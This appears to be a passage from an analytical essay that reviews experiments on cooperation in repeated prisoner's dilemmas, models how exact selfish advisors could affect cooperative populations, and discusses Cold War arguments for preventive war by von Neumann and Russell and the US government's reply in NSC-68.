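Garza, Becker and Kugler used two more games to try to separate fear from greed. In Chicken, a greedy player competes and a frightened one gives way. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, so greed gives no reason to defect. Fear does, because a player who cooperates alone does badly. Groups were more competitive than individuals in both games, by similar amounts. The difference was significantly larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where fear and greed both favour defection. So both motives seem to help make groups more competitive.

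Fear and greed can lead a group to defect in a single round, but so can correct selfish reasoning, so it is difficult to tell whether reasoning was the cause. In an experiment by Morgan and Tindale, a single member who wanted to defect led the whole group to defect more than half the time. That member may have convinced the others with a sound argument, or may only have made them feel free to do what they already wanted.

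Repeated matches can do more to separate the explanations, but players in the psychologists' experiments typically had just one match and knew only roughly when it would end, according to Cooper and Kagel (2023) in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. These experiments therefore couldn't show what groups do after finishing one match and starting another with someone new.

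### Ten-round matches with experience

John Kagel and Peter McGee gave players that chance in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (2016). They compared 51 two-person teams with 52 individuals over seven matches of ten rounds each. Teammates discussed their moves in messages that the researchers could read afterwards.

In the first match, teams cooperated less than individuals, consistent with the discontinuity effect. In later matches they cooperated as much or more. Cooper and Kagel add that the experienced teams' extra cooperation came in the early rounds. Teams cooperated less than individuals at the end of a match.

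| | Teams | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated in the last round of at least one match** | 9.8% (5 of 51) | 26.9% (14 of 52) |
| **Median round of first defection, last match** | 7 | 9 |

So teams learned to cooperate early and to stop cooperating sooner. Fear alone can't explain this, because a frightened team would have kept defecting from the start. Greed can explain it only if the teams also understood that early cooperation would earn them more. Their behavior looks a lot like what calibrated advice would recommend.

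The last-round figures are weaker evidence of better reasoning than they appear. Suppose a team cooperates in the last round only if both members would have done so alone. If 26.9% of people are willing, two people picked at random will both be willing about 7% of the time, which is not far from the 9.8% that Kagel and McGee found for teams. Teams could therefore cooperate less just because one reluctant member can prevent it, and that member might be the better reasoner or only the less generous one.

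Earlier defection also lowered everyone's earnings. With the standard payoffs, two players who defect from round 9 onward earn 46 points each, and two who defect from round 7 onward earn 42.

### What teammates told each other

The discussions show what persuaded people. Teams talked about how much more they could earn if both sides cooperated, and about the danger of cooperating while the other team defected. As the end of the match approached, they tried to guess when the other team would defect and planned to defect one round earlier.

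A team that expected a defection in round 10 would decide to defect in round 9, generally without considering that its opponents might have made the same plan. This reasoning takes only one step of the backward argument. It also fits poorly with the reputation model, in which players think carefully about what the other side believes about them.

Even so, players who reason only one step at a time can unravel cooperation over several matches, because they learn from experience the steps that nobody worked out in advance. An exact advisor could work out every step before the first match, but it would recommend acting on them only if it expected the other side to do the same.

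Kagel and McGee computed how much players could have gained by defecting earlier. Moving the first defection one round earlier would have raised earnings by 5.0% in one calculation and 1.6% in the other. Moving it a second round earlier would have raised earnings by a further 1.6% in the first calculation but lowered them by 0.9% in the second.

For comparison, if everyone else starts defecting in round 9 at the standard payoffs, a player who starts defecting in round 8 instead of round 9 gains 2 points, or 4.3%. The average gain is usually smaller when partners start defecting in different rounds.

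The gains from a second round were much smaller than those from the first, or negative. A selfish advisor with these figures would probably have told players to defect slightly earlier, not in round 1. Because the gains were small to begin with, players who noticed them only vaguely had little reason to defect earlier. This may partly explain why teams, with two people looking for an advantage, moved further toward early defection in seven matches than individuals did.

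### When the last round is unknown

If better reasoners defect because the match has a known end, they should cooperate more when it doesn't. Cooper and Kagel tested this with a very similar design. Each match had a 90% chance of continuing after every round, so matches lasted ten rounds on average. They compared 58 two-person teams with 104 individuals, all undergraduates at Ohio State University.

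Each round paid 105 to each side for mutual cooperation and 75 for mutual defection. If only one side defected, it got 175 and the other got 5. If your opponent cooperates until you defect, doing the same earns you an average of 1,050 over the match, and always defecting earns 850. If your opponent always defects, the two plans earn 680 and 750 respectively. Cooperation is the better plan if the chance of a cooperative opponent is above about 26%, which is well above the one in nine needed in the ten-round match with standard payoffs.

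Teams and individuals rarely cooperated in the early matches, and teams cooperated slightly less than individuals. Cooperation then rose significantly faster among teams, until they were cooperating more than individuals. The most common strategy among inexperienced teams was to defect in every round, but over half of the teams that started with it later switched to a more cooperative one, and few of those switched back.

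According to their discussions, the teams started by defecting because they feared their opponents would. They usually talked for a long time, sometimes across several matches, before they tried anything else. Then they decided to cooperate for a few rounds, hoping the other side would follow. They rarely worked out a complete strategy and instead agreed on the first few moves and improvised after that, so moves that looked like tit-for-tat were often just a series of reactions.

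This is a friendlier form of strategic teaching than extortion. Cooper and Kagel found that such one-sided attempts were the main reason cooperation increased.

Teams in this experiment could talk only to their own members. One complained that "this is all so hard without communication." In *Cooperation through communication*, Kagel (2018) let opponents talk freely in matches of known length, and 95% to 100% of both teams and individuals cooperated in the first round. They talked mostly about how much more both sides could earn by cooperating, and very little about punishment. When someone defected early, the two sides usually had to compensate the injured player before cooperation could resume.

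The backward argument applies just as well to players who can talk, because nothing binds them to their promises. Kagel's result is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that teams will work out this argument and refuse to cooperate. It also suggests that much of the initial gap between teams and individuals came from uncertainty about what the other side would do, which a short conversation could mostly remove.

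### Better reasoning or different motives?

Gary Bornstein, who also ran centipede experiments with groups, wrote in a summary quoted by Müller and Tan that groups are "more selfish and more sophisticated" than individuals. An advisor that serves its client's existing goals should make the client more sophisticated without making them more selfish. The team experiments can therefore show how advice would affect cooperation only to the extent that we can separate the effects of sophistication from those of selfishness.

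The dictator game requires almost no reasoning, because one side decides how much money to give the other. In an experiment by Luhan, Kocher and Sutter, groups of three gave almost 40% less than individuals. Charness and Sutter, in *Suggested further reading*, add that people whose group had given little later gave less when deciding alone. Nobody needed a teammate to explain the payoffs, so the discussion probably changed what people wanted, or what they felt able to justify.

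But groups aren't always less generous than individuals. Cason and Mui had pairs discuss the same decision face to face and found no reduction in generosity. When the two members disagreed, the more generous one had more influence. According to Kugler and colleagues, Luhan and his co-authors thought the results differed because Cason and Mui's groups were smaller, talked in person and had to collect their payment at the front of the room. If so, groups are selfish partly because they are anonymous, and researchers can change the result by changing how members meet. Kagel and McGee's teams exchanged typed messages, which is closer to the conditions under which groups gave less.

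Being responsible for someone else's earnings could also make players more cautious. In Charness and Jackson's Stag Hunt experiment, about a third of people changed their behaviour when their choice also determined a partner's payment, and nearly 90% of those who changed chose the safer option. In a prisoner's dilemma, such caution would lead to defection.

Cooper and Kagel tested whether responsibility for a partner could explain their results. They paired some players with a silent partner, who shared the outcome but had no say in the decisions. These players behaved much like people playing alone, so responsibility explains little of the difference between teams and individuals, at least in their experiment. The difference came mainly from discussing the game and deciding together, but that could both improve people's reasoning and change their motives.

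A market game in *Who acts more like a game theorist?* (Müller and Tan, 2011) provides more evidence that sophistication needn't mean defection. One firm, the leader, chose how much to produce, and a second firm, the follower, chose after seeing that amount. The price fell as their total output rose. In equilibrium, the leader produces 12 units and earns 72, and the follower produces 6 and earns 36. If both produced 6, each would earn 72, so the leader would lose nothing and the follower would earn twice as much. But a selfish follower would respond to a leader's 6 units by producing 9, which would earn the follower 81 and leave the leader with 54.

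In markets that lasted one round, groups of three and individuals behaved about the same. Over 15 rounds, groups moved further from the equilibrium than individuals did. Leader groups produced less than individual leaders, and follower groups departed further than individual followers from the response that maximised profit in that round.

Müller and Tan think discussion brought different kinds of people into contact. Some followers always maximised their profit for the current round. Others rewarded leaders who produced little and punished those who produced a lot, though some of them stopped in the last round, when there were no later rounds to influence. In a group, a member who sees the long-run value of rewarding can argue for it to one who looks only at the current round. If this happened, more reasoning moved behaviour further from the textbook solution of each round because people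 were thinking beyond that round.

Taken together, these experiments most plausibly show that teams are quicker to learn what pays against the people they meet. They learn to cooperate when it pays and stop sooner when it is about to stop paying. Greater selfishness probably helps explain why they defect so readily near the end, but selfishness alone wouldn't make them better at starting cooperation.

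### How far a team resembles an advisor

Two students with the same instructions can point out each other's mistakes, but neither has records of how other people play. The teams in both prisoner's dilemma experiments defected too much at first because they feared their opponents, and they had to learn from experience that cooperation could earn them more. An advisor giving calibrated advice could have told them this before the first round, while one giving equilibrium advice would have agreed with their fear and might have kept them from finding out that it was exaggerated.

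Teams also change course less readily than an exact advisor would. When teammates in Cooper and Kagel's study disagreed about whether to change what they were doing, they made no change 87% of the time, which helped keep cooperation stable once it had started. An exact advisor would recommend a change as soon as it expected any gain.

Teammates also have a stake in the game that advisors lack. In Cooper and Kagel's experiment, each member received the team's full payoff, so a person who proposed defecting was proposing to earn money for a teammate too. When a player has an advisor, only the player profits from defecting, which may make it harder to justify, unless the player shifts some of the blame onto the advice.

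In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Kagel and his co-authors, teams played only against other teams. The closest evidence on teams playing against individuals is contradictory. Wildschut, Insko and Pinter found the most competition between two groups, the least between two individuals, and an intermediate amount between a group and an individual. Morgan and Tindale found no sign that players cared whether they faced a group or an individual. Kagel's teams also played only seven matches, too few to show whether their first defection would have settled at round 7 or kept moving towards round 1.

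## Whether a few optimisers unravel a cooperative population

Mao and colleagues studied how far cooperation would eventually unravel by bringing the same people back every weekday for four weeks. The first defection came progressively earlier for about a week and then stopped getting earlier, although more than half of the players had by then learned to defect before their partners did.

### Twenty days of ten-round matches

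Mao and colleagues recruited 113 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Ninety-four stayed to the end, and the dropouts had played much like everyone else. Each day they played 20 ten-round matches with the standard payoffs, each against a randomly chosen, anonymous partner. On average they completed 375 matches, more than ten times as many as Embrey and colleagues' students.

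The first week resembled a longer version of a single laboratory session. Players settled on threshold strategies, and their thresholds moved earlier. The unraveling partly reversed at the start of each new day. On average, cooperation in the first match of a day was 17 percentage points higher in round 9, and 14 points higher in round 10, than in the last match of the day before. The timing of the first defection changed significantly from day to day until day 7, after which Mao and colleagues detected no change. Their test could have missed a small drift, but cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 levelled off at about the same time.

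By then the players had split into two groups. Most of the 58 people in the first group initially cooperated for as long as their partner did, then switched to defecting from round 10, and often later from round 9, 8 or 7. Mao and colleagues classed the other 36 people (38%) as *resilient cooperators*. In at least 80% of matches from day 7 onward, these players never defected first, despite long experience of partners defecting near the end. They earned about as much as the others on day 1 and less on every day after that.

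Two other pieces of evidence support the estimate that about 40% of players never defect first. If that is right and pairs form at random, 16% of matches should have no defection, and the actual share stayed between 15% and 20% throughout. In a survey at the end, 38 people said they had deliberately resisted the temptation to defect first, and 33 of them were among the 36 whom Mao and colleagues had identified from their moves.

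Limited reasoning is a poor explanation for these players' behaviour. If their answers are honest, they had noticed the extra points and watched other people take them for weeks, but still didn't want them.

Players cooperated more than 84% of the time overall, which is high for this kind of experiment. The payoffs were mild and the matches fairly long, both of which tend to raise cooperation. Players also knew that the experiment would last four weeks, and could have worked out that they would keep meeting the same people. Each of the two daily sessions had only about 50 players, so a player met each of the others roughly eight times without being able to recognise them. Mao and colleagues accept that cooperation might not last as well among people who never expect to meet again.

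### How many resilient cooperators are needed

Unraveling that seems to stop for two weeks might only have slowed down, so Mao and colleagues simulated 100 players over a longer period. A fixed share never defected first. Each of the others counted the strategies that past partners had used, calculated what every threshold would earn against that record, and nearly always chose one of the best.

With no resilient cooperators, the simulated players were defecting from round 1 within 400 matches. With 40% resilient cooperators, the most common plan among the rest was to defect from round 9, and many others defected from round 8 or 10. This was much like the real players' behaviour and was still stable after 4,000 matches. Mao and colleagues also varied the share of resilient cooperators and found a sharp change at about 10%. Below that, all the other players ended up defecting from round 1,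 while above it their first defection moved quickly to later rounds as the share rose.

The simulation answers the objection that learning had merely become too slow to see. It can't show whether resilient cooperators would eventually give up, because the simulated ones were built never to do so. Some real players did. More than 40% of players seemed to be resilient cooperators at first, and one who later changed wrote, "I was only being cheated over and over again in the final rounds." This player at first began defecting in round 10, later in round 9, and finally in round 8.

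### A population that takes advice

The simulated players learned gradually because each new match added little to a long record. An advisor might react much faster. Suppose a share r of the population never defects first, and everyone else follows an advisor that best responds to the last match. In the first match, all the advised players defect from round 10 on.

With r at 40%, the advisor compares the following average earnings before each new match. (No other plan does better than the best of these three.)

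| Advised players last defected from | Defect one round earlier | Defect from the same round | Wait until round 10 | New advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 10** | 50 | 49.6 | 49.6 | Round 9 |
| **Round 9** | 48 | 47.6 | 47.2 | Round 8 |
| **Round 8** | 46 | 45.6 | 46 | Round 7 or 10 |
| **Round 7** | 44 | 43.6 | 44.8 | Round 10 |

In the last row, for example, a player who waits until round 10 to defect earns 52 with each resilient partner (40% of partners) and 40 with each partner who defects from round 7 (the other 60%), an average of 44.8. Defecting from round 6 earns 44 with every partner. So the advised players move their first defection from round 10 to 9 to 8, perhaps to 7, and then all return to round 10 and start again.

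They turn back because getting in first is worth the same 4 points however early the others defect, while the price of getting in first keeps rising. If the advised players last defected from round k, going one round earlier earns 2k + 30 from everyone. Waiting until round 10 earns 52 from resilient cooperators and 2k + 26 from the rest. Waiting is therefore better when

r × (26 − 2k) > 4

The left side grows as k falls, because a player who defects earlier gives up more rounds of cooperation with the resilient partners. With r at 30%, the advised players shift their first defection to as early as round 6 before moving it later again. With r at 15%, they shift it to round 1 before returning to round 10. If r is above 50%, they always wait until round 10, the last round, so nearly half of a population can be perfect optimisers without causing earlier defection.

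Once the advised players defect from round 1, they can't defect any earlier, so they can only continue doing that or wait until round 10. Their partners are now a mixture of cooperators and constant defectors, and against that mixture, as before, waiting is better only if r is above 10%. Below that, the advice becomes "defect from round 1" and stays there. Mao and colleagues found the sharp change in their simulations at about the same share.

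The repeated swings come from the simplifying assumption that everyone receives new advice and acts on it at the same time. Real clients would consult their advisors at different times, and a sensible advisor would use records from more than one match. An exact advisor would recommend no changes if the population had a certain mixture of plans. With r at 40%, that mixture is 10% of the whole population defecting from round 10, 30% from round 9 and 20% from round 8. All three plans then earn 47.2 points on average, and no other plan earns more, while resilient cooperators earn 46.2.

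That mixture is very close to the experimental result. In both, defecting from round 9 is the most common plan after resilient cooperation. Players in the mixture average 46.8 points, which with these payoffs means they cooperate 84% of the time. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that replacing the 58 less cooperative players with perfect optimisers would have changed little. Those players were already doing nearly as well as a selfish player could against the other 36.

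### When a minority sets the outcome

To judge more generally whether a few irrational people matter, economists distinguish between *strategic complements* and *strategic substitutes*. In *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, Fehr and Tyran (2005) explain that two people's actions are complements if an increase in one person's action gives the other a reason to increase theirs, and substitutes if it gives the other a reason to do less. Prices set by competing shops are usually complements, since a rival's price rise makes it profitable to raise your own. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, their quantities are usually substitutes.

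Haltiwanger and Waldman modelled populations in which some people form better expectations than others, in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989). When actions are strategic complements, naive players have a disproportionate influence because rational players do best by partly copying them. When actions are strategic substitutes, rational players do the opposite of what naive players do, which cancels out much of the naive players' effect.

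Fehr and Tyran observed the first case in a laboratory. Groups of four people set prices that were strategic complements, and halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two-thirds, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6. Prices adjusted fairly quickly when the payoff tables showed real values. When the tables showed nominal values, prices stayed too high for a long time, even though players could find their best reply to any prices they expected by picking the largest number in a column. The difficulty was predicting what the other players would do. An exact advisor with a correct forecast would have told its client to keep the price high too. Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, then compared complements directly with substitutes. Prices adjusted very slowly under complements and extremely quickly under substitutes,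 where expectations were also more rational.

The ten-round match has some of both. If you know when your partner will start defecting, your best response is to start one round earlier. Thresholds are then complements, because the longer your partner waits, the more reason you have to wait, and optimisers partly copy the resilient cooperators. Optimisers playing only each other would defect from round 1, but when 40% of the population are resilient cooperators, the optimisers' average threshold in the stable mixture is nearly round 9.

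But complementarity also spreads unraveling from one optimiser to the next, and would spread it back to round 1 if thresholds did not become substitutes at some point. In the table, when the other advised players move their threshold from round 8 to round 7, the best advice moves later, to round 10. At that point, a player has too little left to gain from the other optimisers and gains more by staying with the people who will cooperate to the end.

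Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, make a similar argument about selfishness. A selfish minority can produce an uncooperative outcome if its behaviour gives everyone else a reason to act selfishly, and a minority who care about others can produce a cooperative outcome if their behaviour makes cooperation profitable for the selfish. They conclude that which minority prevails depends on the incentives in the game.

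Whether optimisers end cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can depend on the number of rounds. Suppose that 80% of people are like the fair-minded player in Fehr and Schmidt's model, who cooperates in a single round only if she thinks the other player is more than five-sixths (about 83%) likely to do so. The other 20% are selfish and always defect. The chance of meeting a cooperator is then at most 80%, so the fair-minded players should defect too. But in a ten-round match with 20% resilient cooperators and 80% optimisers, there is a stable mixture in which nobody defects before round 6.

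An advisor that makes people more selfish or more exact would therefore reduce cooperation most in single encounters, where people already cooperate less.

### If less successful strategies die out

All these calculations assume that the share of resilient cooperators stays the same even though they earn less. In evolutionary models, by contrast, higher-earning strategies spread at the expense of lower-earning ones, either because people copy success or because unsuccessful players leave.

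This is how cooperation eventually disappeared in Nachbar's simulations. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) also explained that cooperators had done better in Axelrod's better-known simulations partly because Axelrod had excluded the strategies that would have beaten them. Axelrod's restricted game had many equilibria in which everyone cooperated and none in which everyone defected, whereas the unrestricted game has equilibria in which everyone defects and none in which everyone cooperates.

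Nachbar said that paths with long delays before cooperation disappeared "pseudo converge", meaning that they seem to have settled when they haven't. One reason for the delays may be that selection against resilient cooperators weakens as they become rarer. In the ten-round match, a resilient cooperator loses 2 points compared with someone who defects in round 10, but only if nobody has defected before then. This loss averages 1 point per match in the stable mixture with 40% resilient cooperators, and half a point with 20%, because fewer matches reach round 10 without a defection. Twenty days of stable play, or even 4,000 simulated matches with a fixed share, can't rule out such a slow decline.

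Guttman (1996), in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, was more optimistic. His model combines rational players with players who follow tit-for-tat, and evolution determines the mixture. The reputation model of Kreps and colleagues assumes that players doubt whether their partner is committed. In Guttman's model, this doubt arises because the population contains both types, and rational players respond to it by cooperating. He predicts that people will cooperate more in societies where they seldom move away. If so, the effect of advisors should also depend on whether their clients deal with neighbours or strangers.

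### Cooperators who give slightly less

Cooperation can also decay without any optimisers, if cooperators contribute slightly less than they see others contribute. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, studied this with 140 students in Zurich. Groups of four played a public-goods game in which each player had 20 tokens and every token given to the common pool returned 0.4 to each member. In one part, students filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. In the other, they played ten rounds in changing groups and also guessed what the others would give.

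By their tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Most of the rest gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, or fitted no clear pattern. Averaging all the tables gives a simple rule:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

If everyone followed this rule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, an average of 8 tokens would fall to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1. Actual contributions fell more slowly, partly because students gave more weight to their old beliefs than to what they had just observed.

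Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations to find out what caused the decline. When they replaced the students with simulated players who contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed at 8 tokens, even if those players revised their beliefs as slowly as real people. When every player instead followed the students' average rule, contributions fell almost as they had in the experiment, although none of these players was a free rider. Free riders sped up the decline but weren't necessary for it. The students had answered ten control questions correctly, but some of what looked like matching others' contributions may still have been confusion.

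A threshold player acts much like these imperfect matchers when they defect one round before they expect their partner to. Unlike them, the resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment fully matched their partner's cooperation through round 10 and started each match afresh. If a partner defected in round 9, they defected in round 10, then cooperated fully with the next partner. If they had carried their disappointment from one match to the next, as Fischbacher and Gächter's students did, the share of people worth cooperating with could have fallen too low to keep the optimisers from defecting earlier.

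Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that cooperation needs other support to last, such as punishment, rewards, communication or well-designed institutions. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, adds *assortative interaction*, where cooperators tend to meet other cooperators. Mao and colleagues' players had none of these supports except the ability to defect in reply, yet they kept cooperating for four weeks. So these supports aren't always necessary, at least where enough people fully match others' cooperation. The supports could still matter a great deal if advice made such people rarer.

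Exact advisors would respond differently to punishment than to partner choice. A fine of more than 2 points for defecting on a cooperator would remove the gain from defecting in round 10. But if imposing the fine lowers the punisher's own payoff and the two players will never meet again, a purely selfish advisor will advise against it. Punishment would then depend on people willing to ignore that advice, much like the students who turned down extortionate programs even though this lowered their own payoffs.

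Partner choice needs no such sacrifice. Suppose players can see each other's past matches and choose whom to play. Resilient cooperators who choose each other earn 50 points per match, while optimisers left to play among themselves unravel to 30. Defecting in round 10 would still gain 2 points, but it could cost up to 20 in every later match. An exact advisor would tell its client to keep a clean record, at least until few matches remained. (If everyone knew which match was the last, the backward argument could start again from there.)

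### Telling people what their cooperation costs

Mao and colleagues didn't test how resilient cooperators would respond to hearing every day how much more they could have earned. Players saw their own earnings but had to guess at this difference, whereas an advisor would tell them.

Resilient cooperators might consider their loss from cooperating small. In the stable mixture, they lose 1 point in 47, or about 2%. Players earned an average of $4.47 a day, so resilient cooperation would cost roughly 9 cents a day.

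The effect would also depend on why players cooperated. In the exit survey, some said they wanted a good result for both people, and others mentioned fairness or guilt about defecting first. These players had already weighed the loss against those concerns, so a more exact figure for it should persuade few of them. Others thought cooperating was in their own interest because the experiment was so long. The advisor could show them that they were mistaken, or at least that they would earn more by defecting near the end. A last group seemed to cooperate by reflex and gave no further reason. Mao and colleagues don't report the size of each group, which would be the most useful figure here.

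There is some reason to expect losses. The player who complained of being cheated also mentioned watching the daily bonus go down. A daily report of points lost could make people give less, as the rankings in Andreoni's experiment did.

Each person who took the advice would gain a little at first and then lose more as the others adjusted. If half of the resilient cooperators took it, their share of the population would fall from 40% to 20%. Once the advice had stabilised again, the optimisers would earn 43.2 points per match instead of 47.2. The converts would also earn 43.2, down from the 46.2 they earned before switching to gain 1 point. An advisor serving a single client would still have given good advice, because in a large population one person's choice barely changes the share of resilient cooperators.

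Early cooperation could survive even if many resilient cooperators took the advice. There were 36 of them among the 94 players, and if 26 had taken it, the remaining 10 would still have made up slightly more than 10% of the population. If one more had taken it, selfish advisors could have settled on defecting from round 1, and everyone who followed their advice would have earned little more than 30.

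## The Cold War argument for preventive war

In January 1950, two experts played the first experimental prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force. Around the same time, some eminent mathematicians, philosophers and officials argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, while the Americans were still far ahead in atomic weapons. They claimed that strict reasoning required this, and the government had to decide whether to take their advice.

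### One hundred rounds at RAND

Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play 100 rounds of a game. The players could communicate only through their moves. The payoffs, in cents, favoured Williams.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

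Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents if both had always defected, and they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that they earned 40 and 65 cents. Given the payoffs, these totals are possible only if they cooperated simultaneously in exactly 60 rounds and Williams cooperated in ten more rounds overall than Alchian. In the full record, Williams cooperated in 78 rounds and Alchian in 68.

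William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1992) reprints the comments Alchian and Williams wrote between rounds, according to Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (2008). Alchian expected Williams to defect and was baffled when he didn't. Williams thought he was teaching Alchian to cooperate and compared it to toilet-training a child. Near the end, Alchian wondered when Williams would defect for a last-minute gain and whether he could defect first. Cooperation broke down just before the last round, according to the economist Barkley Rosser on Econlib (2013).

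Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people don't tend to play Nash equilibria. Nash objected that they had tested one long game rather than 100 separate ones. He agreed that constant defection was the long game's only exact equilibrium, but pointed out that cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting forever, was very nearly an equilibrium too. In Radner's terms it was an epsilon-equilibrium, with an epsilon of 1 cent for Williams. To remove the interaction between rounds, Nash suggested rotating the partners and hiding everyone's choices until the end. Flood and Dresher published his comments but kept their own interpretation.

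Nash was also struck by how much money the two men had failed to earn. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote. He evidently expected better reasoners to cooperate more in a game of this length.

### The argument as an inequality

A *preventive war* is an attack on a rival who isn't about to attack, meant to avoid a worse war later. Its supporters argued that war with the Soviet Union was likely and that Soviet strength was growing, so the United States should fight while it was ahead. In symbols, a state should attack if

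N < p × L

N is the harm the state would suffer from war now, L is the harm from war later, and p is the probability of a later war if the state doesn't attack. If war now would do 30 units of harm and war later 100, the state should attack if a later war is more than 30% likely. If the rival's new weapons would raise the later harm to 300, the threshold falls to 10%.

The reasoning for preventive war resembles that of a player who defects one round before she expects her partner to. But it requires only a forecast that the rival will probably fight at some point, not a known last round or backward induction.

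The probability p must be the chance of a later war if the state follows its best peaceful policy. If an alliance or a stronger defence could make war unlikely, a high p under the current policy shows only that the policy is bad. The argument also assumes that war now would remove the later danger. If an equally costly later war would still have probability r, the condition becomes N < (p − r) × L. In the first example, an r of 15% raises the required p from 30% to 45%.

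The costs must also include everything the state cares about. A government that minds killing people who haven't attacked it should count that in N, much as a fair-minded player counts guilt in the payoff for defecting.

### Von Neumann's certainty

John von Neumann, who founded game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, was one of the Air Force's main advisors on nuclear weapons. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957) reports that after the Second World War he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had its own. He thought world government was inevitable but could not happen while Soviet Communism dominated half the world.

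Blair quotes von Neumann as saying, "With the Russians it is not a question of whether but when." That sets p at 100%. The decision then depends only on whether delay makes war worse. If it does, every day of waiting is a mistake. In his best-known remark, von Neumann extended this reasoning to hours: "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not 1 o'clock?"

This remark comes from Blair's obituary of von Neumann in Life magazine, published on 25 February 1957. Blair dates the remark to 1950 but doesn't say who heard it, so the exact words are uncertain. If the date is right, von Neumann made it after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. By then the argument had become one for striking before the Soviets had many bombs.

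### Russell's ultimatum

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. After the Soviet Union rejected it, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell urged other countries to form an alliance and threaten war unless the Soviets accepted inspection. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed pressuring the Soviets to sign an agreement.

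In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) separates three positions that critics have confused: attacking without conditions, threatening war believing the Soviets would probably give in, and threatening war believing they probably wouldn't. He finds that Russell publicly held the second position from 1945 to 1947 and never held the first.

The difference matters to the calculation. If the Soviets would give in with probability s, and giving in would end the danger, a threat is worth making when

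(1 − s) × N < p × L

If a war now would do 30 units of harm and a later war 100, someone who thinks the Soviets are 80% likely to give in to a threat should make it if a later war is more than 6% likely. Someone who is sure they would refuse should make it only if a later war is more than 30% likely, the same threshold as for an outright attack.

Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, who had sent him a paper proposing compulsory inspection, that he didn't think the Russians would yield without war (Russell, 1948). He predicted that a Soviet invasion would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" unless the West could hold it. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he added.

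Professional strategists had persuaded him that it would be better to wait. They said that in a few years the West would be stronger and the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bombs, whereas for now nothing could stop the Soviets from overrunning Western Europe. They used the same kind of reasoning as von Neumann but thought that N was falling, so they gave the opposite advice about timing. They were wrong about the bomb, as the West learned of the Soviet test sixteen months later.

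Russell later gave conflicting accounts of what he had advocated. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In a 1959 BBC interview he said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, explaining that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." Perkins thinks that the earlier denials were accurate if "preventive war" meant an unconditional attack, but also that Russell later obscured how harsh the Marseille letter had been. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that a conditional threat meant to prevent war shouldn't count as preventive war at all. Blitz's description fits Russell's aim in 1947, but it fits the letter poorly because Russell expected the threat to fail by the time he wrote it.

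### How governments answered

The fullest official reply is in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret April 1950 report by a group under Paul Nitze of the State Department. It considered four policies: continuing as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength.

Nitze's group took the case for war seriously. Some supporters of war said that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world in all but name, and that democracies would probably mobilise only in the crisis of a war. The report called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" but rejected war for several reasons.

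- An atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and its armies could still occupy most of Europe and Asia.
- The long war that followed would destroy much of what the United States wanted to protect in Western Europe.
- Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive".
- Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, so it would be hard to build a stable international order afterwards.

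The first two reasons raise the estimate of N, the third adds a moral harm to N, and the fourth suggests that victory wouldn't end the danger. The report agreed that Soviet strength was growing and predicted that the danger would be greatest around 1954. It proposed pushing that date back by rearming, which could lower both p and L.

NSC-68 was meant to win support for a military build-up. *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson as saying that the document's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. That was a reason to make the alternatives to a build-up look bad, but the military objections to preventive war didn't depend on it.

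Some officials went on arguing for war. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech and President Truman reprimanded him. Days later, Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and he retired soon afterwards. Even if Anderson was right, he had no answer to the objection that the Soviet army could still overrun Europe.

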